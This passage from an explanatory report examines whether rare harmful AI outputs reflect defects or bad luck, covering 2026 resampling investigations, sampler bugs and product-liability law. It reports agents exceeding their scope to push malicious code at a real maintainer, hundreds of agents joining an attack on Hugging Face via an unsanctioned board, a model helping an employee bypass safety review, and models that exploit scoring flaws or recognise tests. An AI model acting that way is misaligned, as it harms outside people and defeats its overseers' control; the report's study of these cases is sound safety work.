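Both calculations assume that the runs were independent, which they were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and material. AISI found that later agents did reuse them. In the extreme case, one Mythos 5 agent might have started the misconduct by itself and the other eight might have followed the traces it left. That would leave one case of spontaneous misconduct in 35 runs, with an interval for the rate of 0.1 to 15 percent.

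The runs also differed in their conditions, so 21 percent is an average over several situations, not the harm rate of any one prompt. Some prompts misled the agent into believing that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. This doesn't explain all the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Resampling avoids the problem of agents influencing each other, because each rerun starts from the same text and leaves nothing for the next. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, took the compaction summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then made up to 16 edits that made it clear the maintainer was a real person with no link to the exercise. The model then continued for up to 50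 turns in a simulation.

With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 reruns, each of which used fresh random numbers. A model with an attack rate below 89 percent would do this less than 5 percent of the time, so unlucky sampling is a poor explanation for the attack. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly about the same situation, it usually answered that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person.

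The random draws mattered more once the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. It attacked in 3 of 25 reruns, or 12 percent (interval about 3 to 31 percent). The same text led to an attack in some runs and not in others, so whether a person came to harm would have depended on the random numbers. The model's disposition still matters, because 12 percent is a very high rate after an explicit prohibition.

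Järviniemi and colleagues also saw signs of momentum. As an attack went on, Mythos 5 answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model reviewed the tool outputs from 25 of these runs and judged that in 18 of them the new evidence suggested the maintainer was real.

To see whether the incident was specific to one transcript, researchers tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent or fewer. The average for Mythos 5 could mean that it has a 60 percent probability of attacking in every scenario, so that chance decides the outcome of each run. It could also mean that the model always attacks in 60 scenarios and never in the other 40, so that chance plays no part.

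Even the runs in which Mythos 5 did no harm are little evidence in its favor. When it did not complete an attack, the reasons it gave were mostly practical barriers, such as trouble opening an account. Claude Opus 5 mostly gave the reason that the attack was out of scope or harmful. Two models with the same harm rate could therefore behave differently if the practical barriers were removed.

### Seven hundred agents and one message board

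Agents influenced each other far more in another incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

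If these were 1,200 independent runs, they would fix the rate of joining very precisely, at 56 to 61 percent. But an agent that reads about the attack may join because others have. Statisticians correct for this by converting n related runs into a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between any two agents' decisions. Nobody has measured ρ here, but a modest value of 0.1 would make the 1,200 agents about as informative as ten independent ones. The interval would then stretch from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths.

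If an agent happens to post a persuasive message on a shared board, the message enters the input of every agent that reads it and can raise the harm rate in hundreds of runs at once. Seven hundred participants could therefore result from a few improbable posts or from a disposition that nearly all the agents shared. An investigator could distinguish these explanations by rerunning the agents with the board empty, and then with different messages on it.

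Anthropic tried something similar with its own models, using a simplified simulation of the attack that included a board where other agents had left notes on how to carry it out. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored attacked it in 38 percent of runs. For these models at least, access to the notes was not enough to cause an attack without a disposition to act on them. OpenAI's agents were different models in a more complicated environment, so this result can't show how they would have behaved without the board.

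### How far the reruns can be trusted

A rerun from the middle of a transcript keeps all the earlier text, including any misconduct. Anthropic warns that a model may misbehave in reruns partly because it is continuing what is already there. The rates therefore apply to a model that has reached that point and don't show how often it would get there.

The number of known incidents can't fill this gap. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million would greatly understate the danger, because most of those runs probably offered no opportunity for a similar attack.

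When Anthropic simulated the exercise from the beginning, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. Another model ran the simulation and actively tried to provoke misconduct, so Anthropic expects these rates to be higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

Simulated responses from outside tools can also distort the results. In all the harmful runs of that exercise, the model correctly treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. It is hard to know whether it would have acted the same way if it had seen convincing evidence of real victims. The real incidents show that a model can mistakenly believe it is in a simulation, but not how often this would happen.

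Both groups used other models to classify the reruns. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, since a grader's errors should affect all conditions similarly. A grader that misclassified one continuing attack in 20 as a stop would produce nearly all of the 5.5 percent. The zeros in two of the edited conditions suggest that the grader was more accurate than that, if those conditions had enough reruns.

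A model may attack more readily than it would in reality if it thinks its victims are simulated, or hold back if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident for a similar reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs. Newer Claude models raised it much more often and attacked much less.

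XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say their data can't show which explanation is right. More reruns of the same simulations would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't answer that question, because a model that recognizes the test in one rerun will probably recognize it in the next.

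## Does an improbable harmful output show a defect or bad luck?

Suppose an investigator resamples a harmful reply and finds that the model produces a similar one once in a million runs. The user was unlucky, since almost any other random draws would have led to a harmless reply. But the product can also be defective, like brakes that fail once in a million stops. People who judge such cases tend to take one of three views.

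### Three views of a one-in-a-million reply

On the strict view, any appreciable probability of grave harm is a defect. The weights, the prompt and the settings determine that probability, so it existed before the user typed anything. If it is one in a million and a million people send the prompt each day, about one of them a day will get the harmful reply, and chance affects only who gets it. The threshold can't be zero, because softmax without truncation gives every possible text some probability, and every model sampled that way would then be defective. A sensible threshold would depend on how bad the harm is and how many people are exposed to it. One in a million may be far too high for working instructions to make a nerve agent but too low to matter for a tasteless joke.

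On the tolerance view, a harmful reply is bad luck if the model's harm rate is within a limit that its maker stated beforehand. The best argument for this view comes from manufacturing. In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, describes how manufacturers first tried to make parts to exact dimensions. This proved impossible, unnecessary and too expensive, and by about 1870 they were setting upper and lower limits instead. Some pieces still fall outside the limits, and both scrapping them and finding the causes cost money, so Shewhart advised reducing the defective fraction only until further reductions cost more than they save.

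The analogy to factory tolerances has two weak points. Shewhart still calls a piece outside the limits defective, even when the factory's process is acceptable under the tolerance. And a factory can inspect a bad piece and scrap it at its own expense, while a harmful reply that gets past a provider's filters reaches a user, who suffers the harm. A fair tolerance for a language model would have to count harm to users as well as the provider's savings.

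Google's response to an incident in November 2024 comes close to the tolerance view. Its chatbot Gemini told a graduate student in Michigan, who was asking about the problems of aging adults, that he was a burden on society and should die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes Google's reply that language models "can sometimes respond with non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. Tom's Guide's *Gemini under fire after telling user to 'please die'* quotes a second statement, in which Google called the message "an isolated incident specific to this conversation". In both statements, Google treated the message as something that such systems occasionally produce. But it gave no tolerance or rate, and it also said that the message violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. A rate alone would also leave out severity, which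 was the concern of the student's sister. She objected that the message could have pushed someone who was considering self-harm over the edge.

There was also some evidence that the incident was not isolated. Citing social media posts, the trade news site PPC Land reported that users who continued the same conversation got further drafts urging the user to die. One said this happened "pretty often" when a message ended with a space. But the continued conversations already contained the first threat, and models tend to produce text similar to what came before, so the later drafts don't show how likely the first one was. Google could have measured that likelihood by resampling from the point just before the first threat.

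The split view holds that a single harmful output is a matter of luck, while the rate of such outputs is a property of the model. If two users send the same prompt under the same settings and only one receives dangerous instructions, nothing about the model explains the difference. The same is true of good outcomes, such as when the agent ended its attack on a real company but did so in only 5.5 percent of reruns. The split view is correct as a description, though the rate depends on the prompt and settings as well as the model. An engineer who says "bad luck" and a critic who says "defect" can both be right, because the engineer means the single output and the critic means the rate.

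The split view doesn't settle whether a rate of one in a million is acceptable, so anyone who holds it has to take a threshold from one of the other two views. Those two are closer than they first appear, because both need a threshold. They differ mainly over whether the maker can set it by weighing costs or whether some harms are too serious for cost to be an excuse.

### How much one harmful reply proves

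An investigator usually starts with a single harmful reply and doesn't know how often the model gives them. Suppose that a sound model would give a harmful reply to one query in a million and a faulty model to one in a hundred, and that before seeing any evidence she puts the odds of a fault at 1 to 99. She can update these odds with Bayes's rule, multiplying them by the probability of the evidence if the model is faulty divided by its probability if the model is sound.

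| What she learns | Probability if sound | Probability if faulty | Odds of a fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test gave a harmful reply | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 101 to 1 |
| Ten million queries led to at least one harmful reply | 0.99995 | almost exactly 1 | 1 to 99 |
| 500 reruns gave no harmful reply | 0.9995 | 0.0066 | 1 to 15,000 |

In the first row, she decided to run one test and the reply was harmful. A faulty model is 10,000 times as likely as a sound one to give such a reply, so the odds of a fault are now about 100 to 1. In the second row, a user of a service that has answered ten million queries posts a screenshot of the same reply. A sound model would have given about ten harmful replies in that many queries, and a faulty one about 100,000. Either model would almost certainly have produced a harmful reply for someone to post, so the screenshot barely changes the odds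 of a fault.

The reply is worded the same in both cases, but she would have learned of the planned test whatever its result, whereas she learned of the ten million queries only because one of them went wrong.

She could learn more from the number of reports if she knew how many harmful replies go unreported. If users report one in ten, a sound model would lead to about one report and a faulty model to about 10,000, so a lone report is strong evidence that the model is sound. If users report only one in 100,000, a faulty model would lead to about one report and a sound model almost certainly to none. A lone report then makes a fault about 37 times as likely as no fault. The reporting rate is seldom known. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, Deming (1971) describes a factory that recorded how many defective items each worker had made but not how many items in total, and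 so had "a numerator but no denominator". User reports have the further problem that they count only some of the harmful replies.

A report of a harmful output is useful mainly for showing an investigator where to look. If it includes the prompt, she can run that prompt 500 times. If a faulty model replies harmfully in 1 percent of runs, it would give at least two harmful replies in 96 percent of such experiments and none in only 0.7 percent. A sound model that replies harmfully once in a million runs would give any harmful replies in only about one experiment in 2,000.

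She should still count the earlier evidence. If her planned test had put the odds at 101 to 1 in favor of a fault, 500 harmless reruns would leave a 40 percent chance of a fault. After 1,000, the chance would be under half a percent.

The example allows only two failure rates, but a real model could have any rate. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs fails 100 times as often as the sound one, yet it would pass the 500-run test 95 percent of the time. Passing the test can therefore rule out the faulty model in the example without showing that the tested model is sound.

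### Common causes and special causes

Knowing the rate doesn't tell the investigator what to repair. Quality engineers first ask whether the variation comes from the process itself or from something that has disturbed it. In his early paper *Quality Control Charts*, Shewhart accepted that no manufacturer can make every unit identical. The aim is a controlled product, which varies over time no more than a steady system of chance causes can explain. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, his 1931 book contrasted these chance causes with assignable causes, which engineers should find and eliminate. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called the two types common causes and special causes.

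In one of Deming's examples, 20 workers doing the same job produce about 2 percent defective items, and they differ from one another no more than chance would explain. None of them can do much about the defects. Managers have to change something that affects everyone, such as the materials, the lighting or the machines, or accept the 2 percent. In another, a skilled worker positioned the stencil for printing figures on dials. Her manager correctly pointed out that every dial she spoiled could have been good. But her weekly count of spoiled dials was stable, and Deming concluded that she could not reduce it without a completely new way of doing the job.

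Random draws are likewise common-cause variation within the sampling process. Any harmful reply in the running example could have been harmless with different random numbers, but the model will keep giving one harmful reply in nineteen, on average, until someone changes the weights, the prompt or the settings.

Deming called common causes of variation "faults of the system", which gives little support to defending a harmful reply as ordinary variation. On this account, showing that a bad result was ordinary moves the responsibility from the worker to the managers. Deming allowed that the best decision is sometimes to accept the process as it is, but someone has to make that decision after comparing the costs.

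A control chart separates the two kinds of variation by showing how far a count is likely to vary by chance. Suppose a provider runs the example prompt 1,000 times every day. The expected number of harmful replies is 52, with a standard deviation of about 7. Shewhart's charts usually set the limits three standard deviations above and below the expected count, which here gives about 31 and 73. A day with 65 harmful replies needs no special explanation, but a day with 100 suggests that something has changed. A process whose count stays between the limits for a year is in statistical control, even though it gives dangerous instructions an average of 52 times a day.

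Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025) explains two ways to confuse special causes with ordinary variation. One is to treat a special cause as ordinary variation and do nothing about a fixable fault. The other is to treat ordinary variation as a special cause and adjust a process that has not changed, which Deming called tampering. The Deming Institute describes his demonstration, which uses a funnel that drops marbles at a target. The marbles scatter even if the funnel stays still. If someone moves the funnel after each drop by the size of the last miss, in the opposite direction, each marble misses by its own random error minus the previous marble's error. This doubles the variance and increases the typical miss by about 41 percent.

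A developer could tighten a model's safety instructions after every reported harm and loosen them after every complaint about a needless refusal. If the harms and the refusals came from an unchanged process, the model's behavior would vary more than if the developer had left the instructions alone and studied how often each occurred.

### When the sampler was broken

Faults in the step that picks tokens have disrupted a major chatbot at least twice. On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users replies that started normally and then would "devolve into nonsense", in the words of a user quoted by Gizmodo. The problem seemed to be confined to GPT-4, according to ITPro's *ChatGPT has gone haywire, and nobody knows why*. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the problem to an optimization released that day. The kernels that carry out the model's arithmetic gave wrong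 results on certain GPU configurations, so the software chose slightly wrong tokens.

When many users of OpenAI's model received gibberish on the same evening, it was easy to tell that the cause was a defect rather than bad luck. A working model practically never writes gibberish of that kind, so ordinary sampling could not have explained so many cases. OpenAI's log shows that the company had identified the issue seven minutes after it announced an investigation.

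Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 were much harder to recognize. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected how tokens were chosen on TPUs, the Google-designed chips that ran Claude for some users.

On August 25, a misconfiguration at Anthropic began occasionally giving a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English replies, and code contained syntax errors. The problem affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Claude Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

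The other fault could remove the best token altogether:

1. The models computed their probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. Two operations could then disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token sometimes vanished from the list of candidates.
2. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround after noticing that tokens occasionally went missing at temperature zero.
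3. In late August 2025, they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the underlying problem.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable candidates. For some batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token.

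Anthropic confirmed that this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. A user could not have distinguished the bug from an unlucky draw, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

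Anthropic says the first complaints, in early August, were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in user feedback. It started to investigate late in the month, when complaints became more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the problem conversations. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, credits detailed user reports with helping to isolate the bugs. The faults were recognizable as special causes because they started on particular dates, after particular software changes, and the two sampling faults appeared on Anthropic's own service but not on the other companies' platforms that offer Claude. Anthropic never reproduced the top-k fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

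InfoQ also quotes a software developer, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on single pieces of code. A unit test could give the sampler a fixed set of probabilities and confirm that the top token is still among the candidates, without collecting thousands of replies. The criticism is fair, but a test that runs the sampler by itself might well miss a bug that depends on batch size and neighboring operations.

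Neither company reported that these faults led to dangerous advice, but the running example shows how one could. If the sampler drops "I can't", only "Sure" is left, and the harm rate rises from 0.052 to 0.9. Suppose a model has a harm rate of one in a million, and its sampler drops the top token from the opening of one reply in a hundred. The harm rate rises to about one in 110, close to that of the faulty model in the Bayesian example. With a real vocabulary, the effect would usually be smaller because the second most probable opening is often another refusal.

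Rerunning the prompt five hundred times on the affected servers would reveal this fault but would not show whether it was in the weights or the sampler. The investigator can find out by running the prompt on a separate copy of the model with a different sampler, or by comparing harm rates between servers and between dates. If the provider stored the random number, a single reply may be enough. In the example, a number of 0.97 should select "Sure", so that reply was an unlucky draw from a working sampler. If the number was 0.60, which should select "I can't", but the reply opened with "Sure", either the sampler was broken or the server's probabilities were wrong.

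A special cause can lie far from the sampler. In a later postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced another wave of complaints to three changes in its coding products and found that the software that runs the model was unaffected.

Unlike the gibberish from OpenAI's model, the threatening Gemini message was fluent, grammatical and addressed to the reader, so "non-sensical" describes it poorly. A sampler that kept choosing wrong tokens would be unlikely to produce it. A single wrong token at the start is harder to rule out, because a working model and sampler can continue fluently from a bad opening.

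### Does removing the draw remove the luck?

Luck still plays a part under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Apart from rounding differences, each prompt then has one reply, which is either harmful or not, but whether a harmful reply appears still depends on which prompts users send.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common ways to word the dangerous request, and that under greedy decoding only 52 of them lead to the instructions, and do so every time. A user who happens to choose one of the 1,000 wordings has a 5.2 percent chance of receiving the instructions. This is the same chance as with the sampled model in the running example, except that it now comes from the user's choice of wording instead of the model's sampling of tokens.

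A user knows nothing that would distinguish the 52 from the rest. Models can react to differences that seem irrelevant to the request, such as the space at the end of a message that one Gemini user blamed. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) reports that minor changes of phrasing could change the name of a story's protagonist from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. A person who types "please" or leaves a stray space is not choosing a dangerous reply, any more than a server is when it picks a seed. If harm from an unlucky seed counts as bad luck, so should harm from an unlucky space. This does not change the argument that the rate is a defect.

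Moving the chance from the reply to the wording of the prompt has practical effects. A user who gets a refusal from a greedy model can't obtain the instructions by sending the same request again, whereas 20 attempts at the sampled model would have about a 65 percent chance of producing them at least once. But anyone who finds one of the 52 wordings can share it, and it will work for everyone. The developer needs only one run to test a wording and can usually reproduce a reported failure. Testing every wording that people might use is impossible, though, so the developer still has to sample from prompts instead of replies.

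### Changing the sampler or changing the model

Changing the temperature, top-k or top-p can make the model's less probable tokens rarer or remove them, but unlike retraining, it can't make a token more probable than one ranked above it. The table adds retraining to the earlier comparison of temperatures. The ordinary request is the running example, and the manipulative request is the prompt for which the logit of "Sure" is 0.5 higher than that of "I can't". The temperature changes apply only to the opening.

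| Repair | Ordinary request | Manipulative request |
|---|---|---|
| None (T = 1) | 0.052 | 0.56 |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.66 |
| Always take the top token | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| Retrain so that "I can't" gains 7 on "Sure" (T = 1) | 0.010 | 0.011 |

For the ordinary request, the easier repair works almost as well as retraining, but for the manipulative request only retraining helps. The last row assumes that retraining improves both requests equally, which is optimistic because training on one kind of request may do little for another. Retraining may also make the model refuse harmless requests. None of the repairs lowers the risk below 0.01, because the model sometimes refuses and then gives the instructions anyway. To remove that remaining risk, the developer would have to change what the model writes after a refusal.

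When the sampler itself is the special cause, the right response is to repair it, because retraining would leave the bug in place. Anthropic replaced approximate top-k with an exact version and moved some operations to 32-bit numbers, accepting a small loss of speed. This fixed the cause, whereas the December 2024 workaround had removed a symptom and hidden the larger problem for eight months. Even a correct repair can slightly change the model's ordinary behavior. Anthropic warned that the exact method might change which tokens are included near the top-p threshold, and that some users might want to adjust their settings.

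When the sampler works and the rate is too high, the developer needs to find out what raises it. One harmful reply is a poor guide, because so many of its details are accidents of the draw. The counterfactual experiments that Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026 explain rates instead:

1. Give a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sample 30 replies to each.
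2. Have a second model pick out unexpected behavior and write a yes-or-no question that detects it.
3. Have an investigating model edit the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, sampling 30 new replies to each version.
4. Measure how far each edit changes the share of replies that show the behavior.
5. Have a judge check whether the experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, was asked to explain a short program containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The function adds the second number to a random one, so for inputs of 10 and 2 it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigating model renamed the parameters "a" and "b". Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the mistake,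 while neutral names such as "multiplier" and "offset" did not.

The parameter names therefore explain why the error rate was 87 percent instead of 3 percent. They don't explain why 4 of the 30 original replies avoided the mistake, since all 30 came from the same prompt, but a developer who wants to prevent the error hardly needs to know that.

In another case, closer to harm, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review and legal oversight. The experiments traced this to a line in the model's instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Someone who had read only that conversation might have blamed random sampling or the model's training. The company that wrote the instructions could fix the problem by deleting the line, without changing the sampler or the weights.

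Karvonen and colleagues left out any behavior that appeared in fewer than 30 percent of replies, because sampling noise would have made its causes too hard to measure. Most of the harms in dispute are much rarer. At the running example's rate of 0.052, 30 replies contain no harmful one about a fifth of the time, so an edit that did nothing could easily look like a cure. With 500 replies to each version, a real cure would be easy to distinguish from chance. At a rate of one in a million, plain resampling would take millions of replies for every edit, so an investigator would have to use the methods for estimating rare events or study a related prompt on which the model fails more often.

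## How do law and ethics treat harm from a chance failure?

Many American courts follow the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under its definition, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reproduces, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised". For example, if a bottle leaves the factory with a crack, its maker is liable however careful it was.

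A product has a design defect if the design itself is too dangerous. The Restatement's test, quoted by Herbosch (2025) in *Liability for AI Agents*, requires that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced a foreseeable risk and that its absence makes the product "not reasonably safe". This test is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

### Cracked bottle or dangerous plan?

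A rare harmful reply fits neither definition well. In the running example, the developer wanted a refusal, but the user got dangerous instructions. If the reply is the product, it resembles the cracked bottle. But if the product is the model with its sampler, it worked as designed, because the code was supposed to return "Sure" for a random number of 0.97.

Herbosch takes the second view, arguing that occasional errors from a model's inherent imperfection are not manufacturing defects, so courts typically judge them as matters of design. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that the Restatement's wording leads to the opposite result. Developers give their safety measures goals such as "filter harmful content", so every harmful output that gets through departs from what the developer intended. In *Recovering Strict Products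 Liability for the Age of AI*, published in The ALI Adviser, he calls the resulting liability a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would avoid it by asking whether the model performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

The disagreement is about whether "intended design" means what the engineers built or what they hoped the model would do. The first reading seems better, since a developer that measures a harm rate of 0.052 and releases the model anyway has shipped what it planned to ship. But when a bug in Anthropic's top-k sampling removed the most probable token in 2025, the affected replies did depart from the design in the ordinary sense.

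Courts decide whether an alternative design was reasonable by weighing costs much as Judge Learned Hand did in 1947. Under his formula, a developer should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the harm times the size of the loss. Suppose one reply in a million causes a loss of $100,000, or ten cents per reply on average. A filter that stops half of these harmful replies saves five cents per reply, so the developer should add it if it costs less than that, even though the harm is rare.

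The alternative also has to be safer for the requests people actually send. Lowering the temperature of the opening to 0.5 reduces harm from the ordinary request but increases it from the manipulative one. At the harm rates calculated earlier, the change increases harm overall if more than about 29 percent of these requests are manipulative.

### "Nobody could have predicted it"

A developer that argues it could not foresee a particular unlucky draw has a weak defense, because, as Herbosch notes, only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found no case in which a developer answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behavior by arguing that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead argued that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when it pointed to its testing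 of GPT-4o in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Courts have therefore rarely had to rule on randomness as a defense.

Ramakrishnan thinks it would fail, because releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be negligent. He cites *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case in which a cricket ball flew out of the ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid said people should not play cricket where they cannot do so without substantial risk. But the club won, because players had hit a ball that far only about six times in thirty years and the chance of hitting anyone was very small. By comparison, a model that answers a million requests a day with a harm rate of one in a million gives about seven harmful replies a week.

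Ramakrishnan also proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong for a human, or violates a clear expectation of safety, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The rule builds on res ipsa loquitur, which lets a jury infer negligence when an accident is of a kind that negligence ordinarily causes. That inference is doubtful for rare outputs, since even a careful developer's model will produce some in ten million replies. Ramakrishnan has a stronger practical argument, which is that developers have most of the expertise and injured people may struggle to find independent experts willing to testify.

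### The pacemakers that nobody tested

European law has gone further toward treating a raised risk as a defect. In 2005, a company that later merged with Boston Scientific warned doctors that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers might gradually decay, which could drain the battery early and stop the device without warning. Surgeons replaced two patients' pacemakers, and the old devices were destroyed before anyone had tested them. When a health insurer sued for the costs, nobody could show that either device had been faulty.

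The ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs (Vierte Kammer)* (2015), is usually called *Boston Scientific*. The court held that if such products belong to a group or production series with a potential defect, a judge may classify each one as defective without proof that it has a fault. It reasoned that patients who depend on such devices are entitled to a particularly high level of safety, and it cited an "abnormal potential for damage", in the English version quoted by DAC Beachcroft. The German court that referred the case had gone further, saying that patients may expect a failure rate close to zero.

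A claimant against a model's developer would need this shortcut less. One pacemaker might have decayed while another from the same series stayed sound, but all users of a model share its weights and settings, so every copy carries the same risk as the group and only the sampled tokens differ. The idea that a raised probability of failure can be a defect even before anything fails does carry over to models.

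The pacemaker judgment may not carry over to ordinary chatbots. In *Defective Products*, the barrister West (2015) reads it as limited to products with special functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. A model that advises patients on drug doses might qualify, but one that suggests recipes probably would not. A claimant must also show damage caused by the defect, which for the pacemaker patients was the replacement operation. A user whose dangerous request was refused has suffered no such damage, even if the model has a high rate of harmful outputs.

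### Europe's new rules for software

*Boston Scientific* interpreted a 1985 directive that the EU is about to replace with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The new directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December that year to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products, including models already on sale, although a substantial software update can make an old product count as a new one.

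The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, include AI systems that people use over the internet but exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book. Dangerous instructions from a chatbot could be either the behavior of a defective system or mere information, and the recitals don't settle which. American courts have faced a similar question about books. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) cites *Winter v. Putnam*, a 1991 case in which a court refused to hold a publisher liable for errors in a mushroom guide. The question is easier when an agent deletes someone's files, because a deletion is not information.

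Only natural persons can claim under these rules, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, or damage to data that they don't use for work at all. The companies that AI agents attacked in the summer of 2026 therefore could not have claimed.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant doesn't have to propose a better design. Warnings help the developer less than they would under Geistfeld's approach, because under the recitals a developer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The recitals also make a manufacturer liable for harm from a product that it designed to be able to "develop unexpected behaviour". That passage concerns products that learn after release, so it applies to unlucky samples from a fixed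 model only by analogy.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court must presume some of this in five situations:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
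| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

The company can try to rebut each presumption. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Such explosions are also rare, but the recitals treat the defect as undisputed without reference to their frequency. The Gemini message telling a student to die might count as this kind of malfunction. A wrong dose in otherwise sensible medical advice would be harder to fit because the error isn't obvious.

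A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure, which can include new documents the company compiles from existing evidence. This should cover harm rates the company has already measured. It is less clear that a court could order the company to run the prompt another 10,000 times. If the company has not kept logs that the law requires, the court presumes a defect.

A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defense will seldom cover a rare harmful output, because enough testing could usually have revealed it, even if the company chose not to pay for that testing. About three million harmless runs, for example, are enough to rule out a rate of one in a million.

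### Proving what a precaution would have changed

In an American negligence case, the claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened but for the developer's carelessness. Herbosch explains that the court only needs to find this more likely than not. A 99 percent probability meets that standard, so the one refusal in a hundred that made the philosophers' strict but-for test fail would not stop a court from finding causation. The law also compares the developer's conduct with what a careful developer would have done, whereas Fenton-Glynn leaves the choice of comparison to the speaker.

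Simply resampling with the precaution in place can mislead the court. Suppose a careful developer would have used a temperature of 0.5 for the opening. A fresh run would be harmless about 99 percent of the time at that temperature and 95 percent of the time at the original one. If the court took the first figure as proof that the precaution would have prevented the harm, the same reasoning would show that changing nothing would have prevented it too.

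The court needs to know how many of the harmed users the precaution would have spared. If it lowers the harm rate from p to q, the limit from the discussion of fixed random numbers implies that it would have spared at least

1 − q/p

of them, whatever the sampler. For a temperature of 0.5, this is 1 − 0.012/0.052, or 77 percent, and the claimant wins. For a temperature of 0.9, which gives a harm rate of 0.041, it guarantees only about 21 percent. The guaranteed share exceeds one half whenever the carelessness more than doubled the risk, a threshold that some American courts use in cases about toxic substances.

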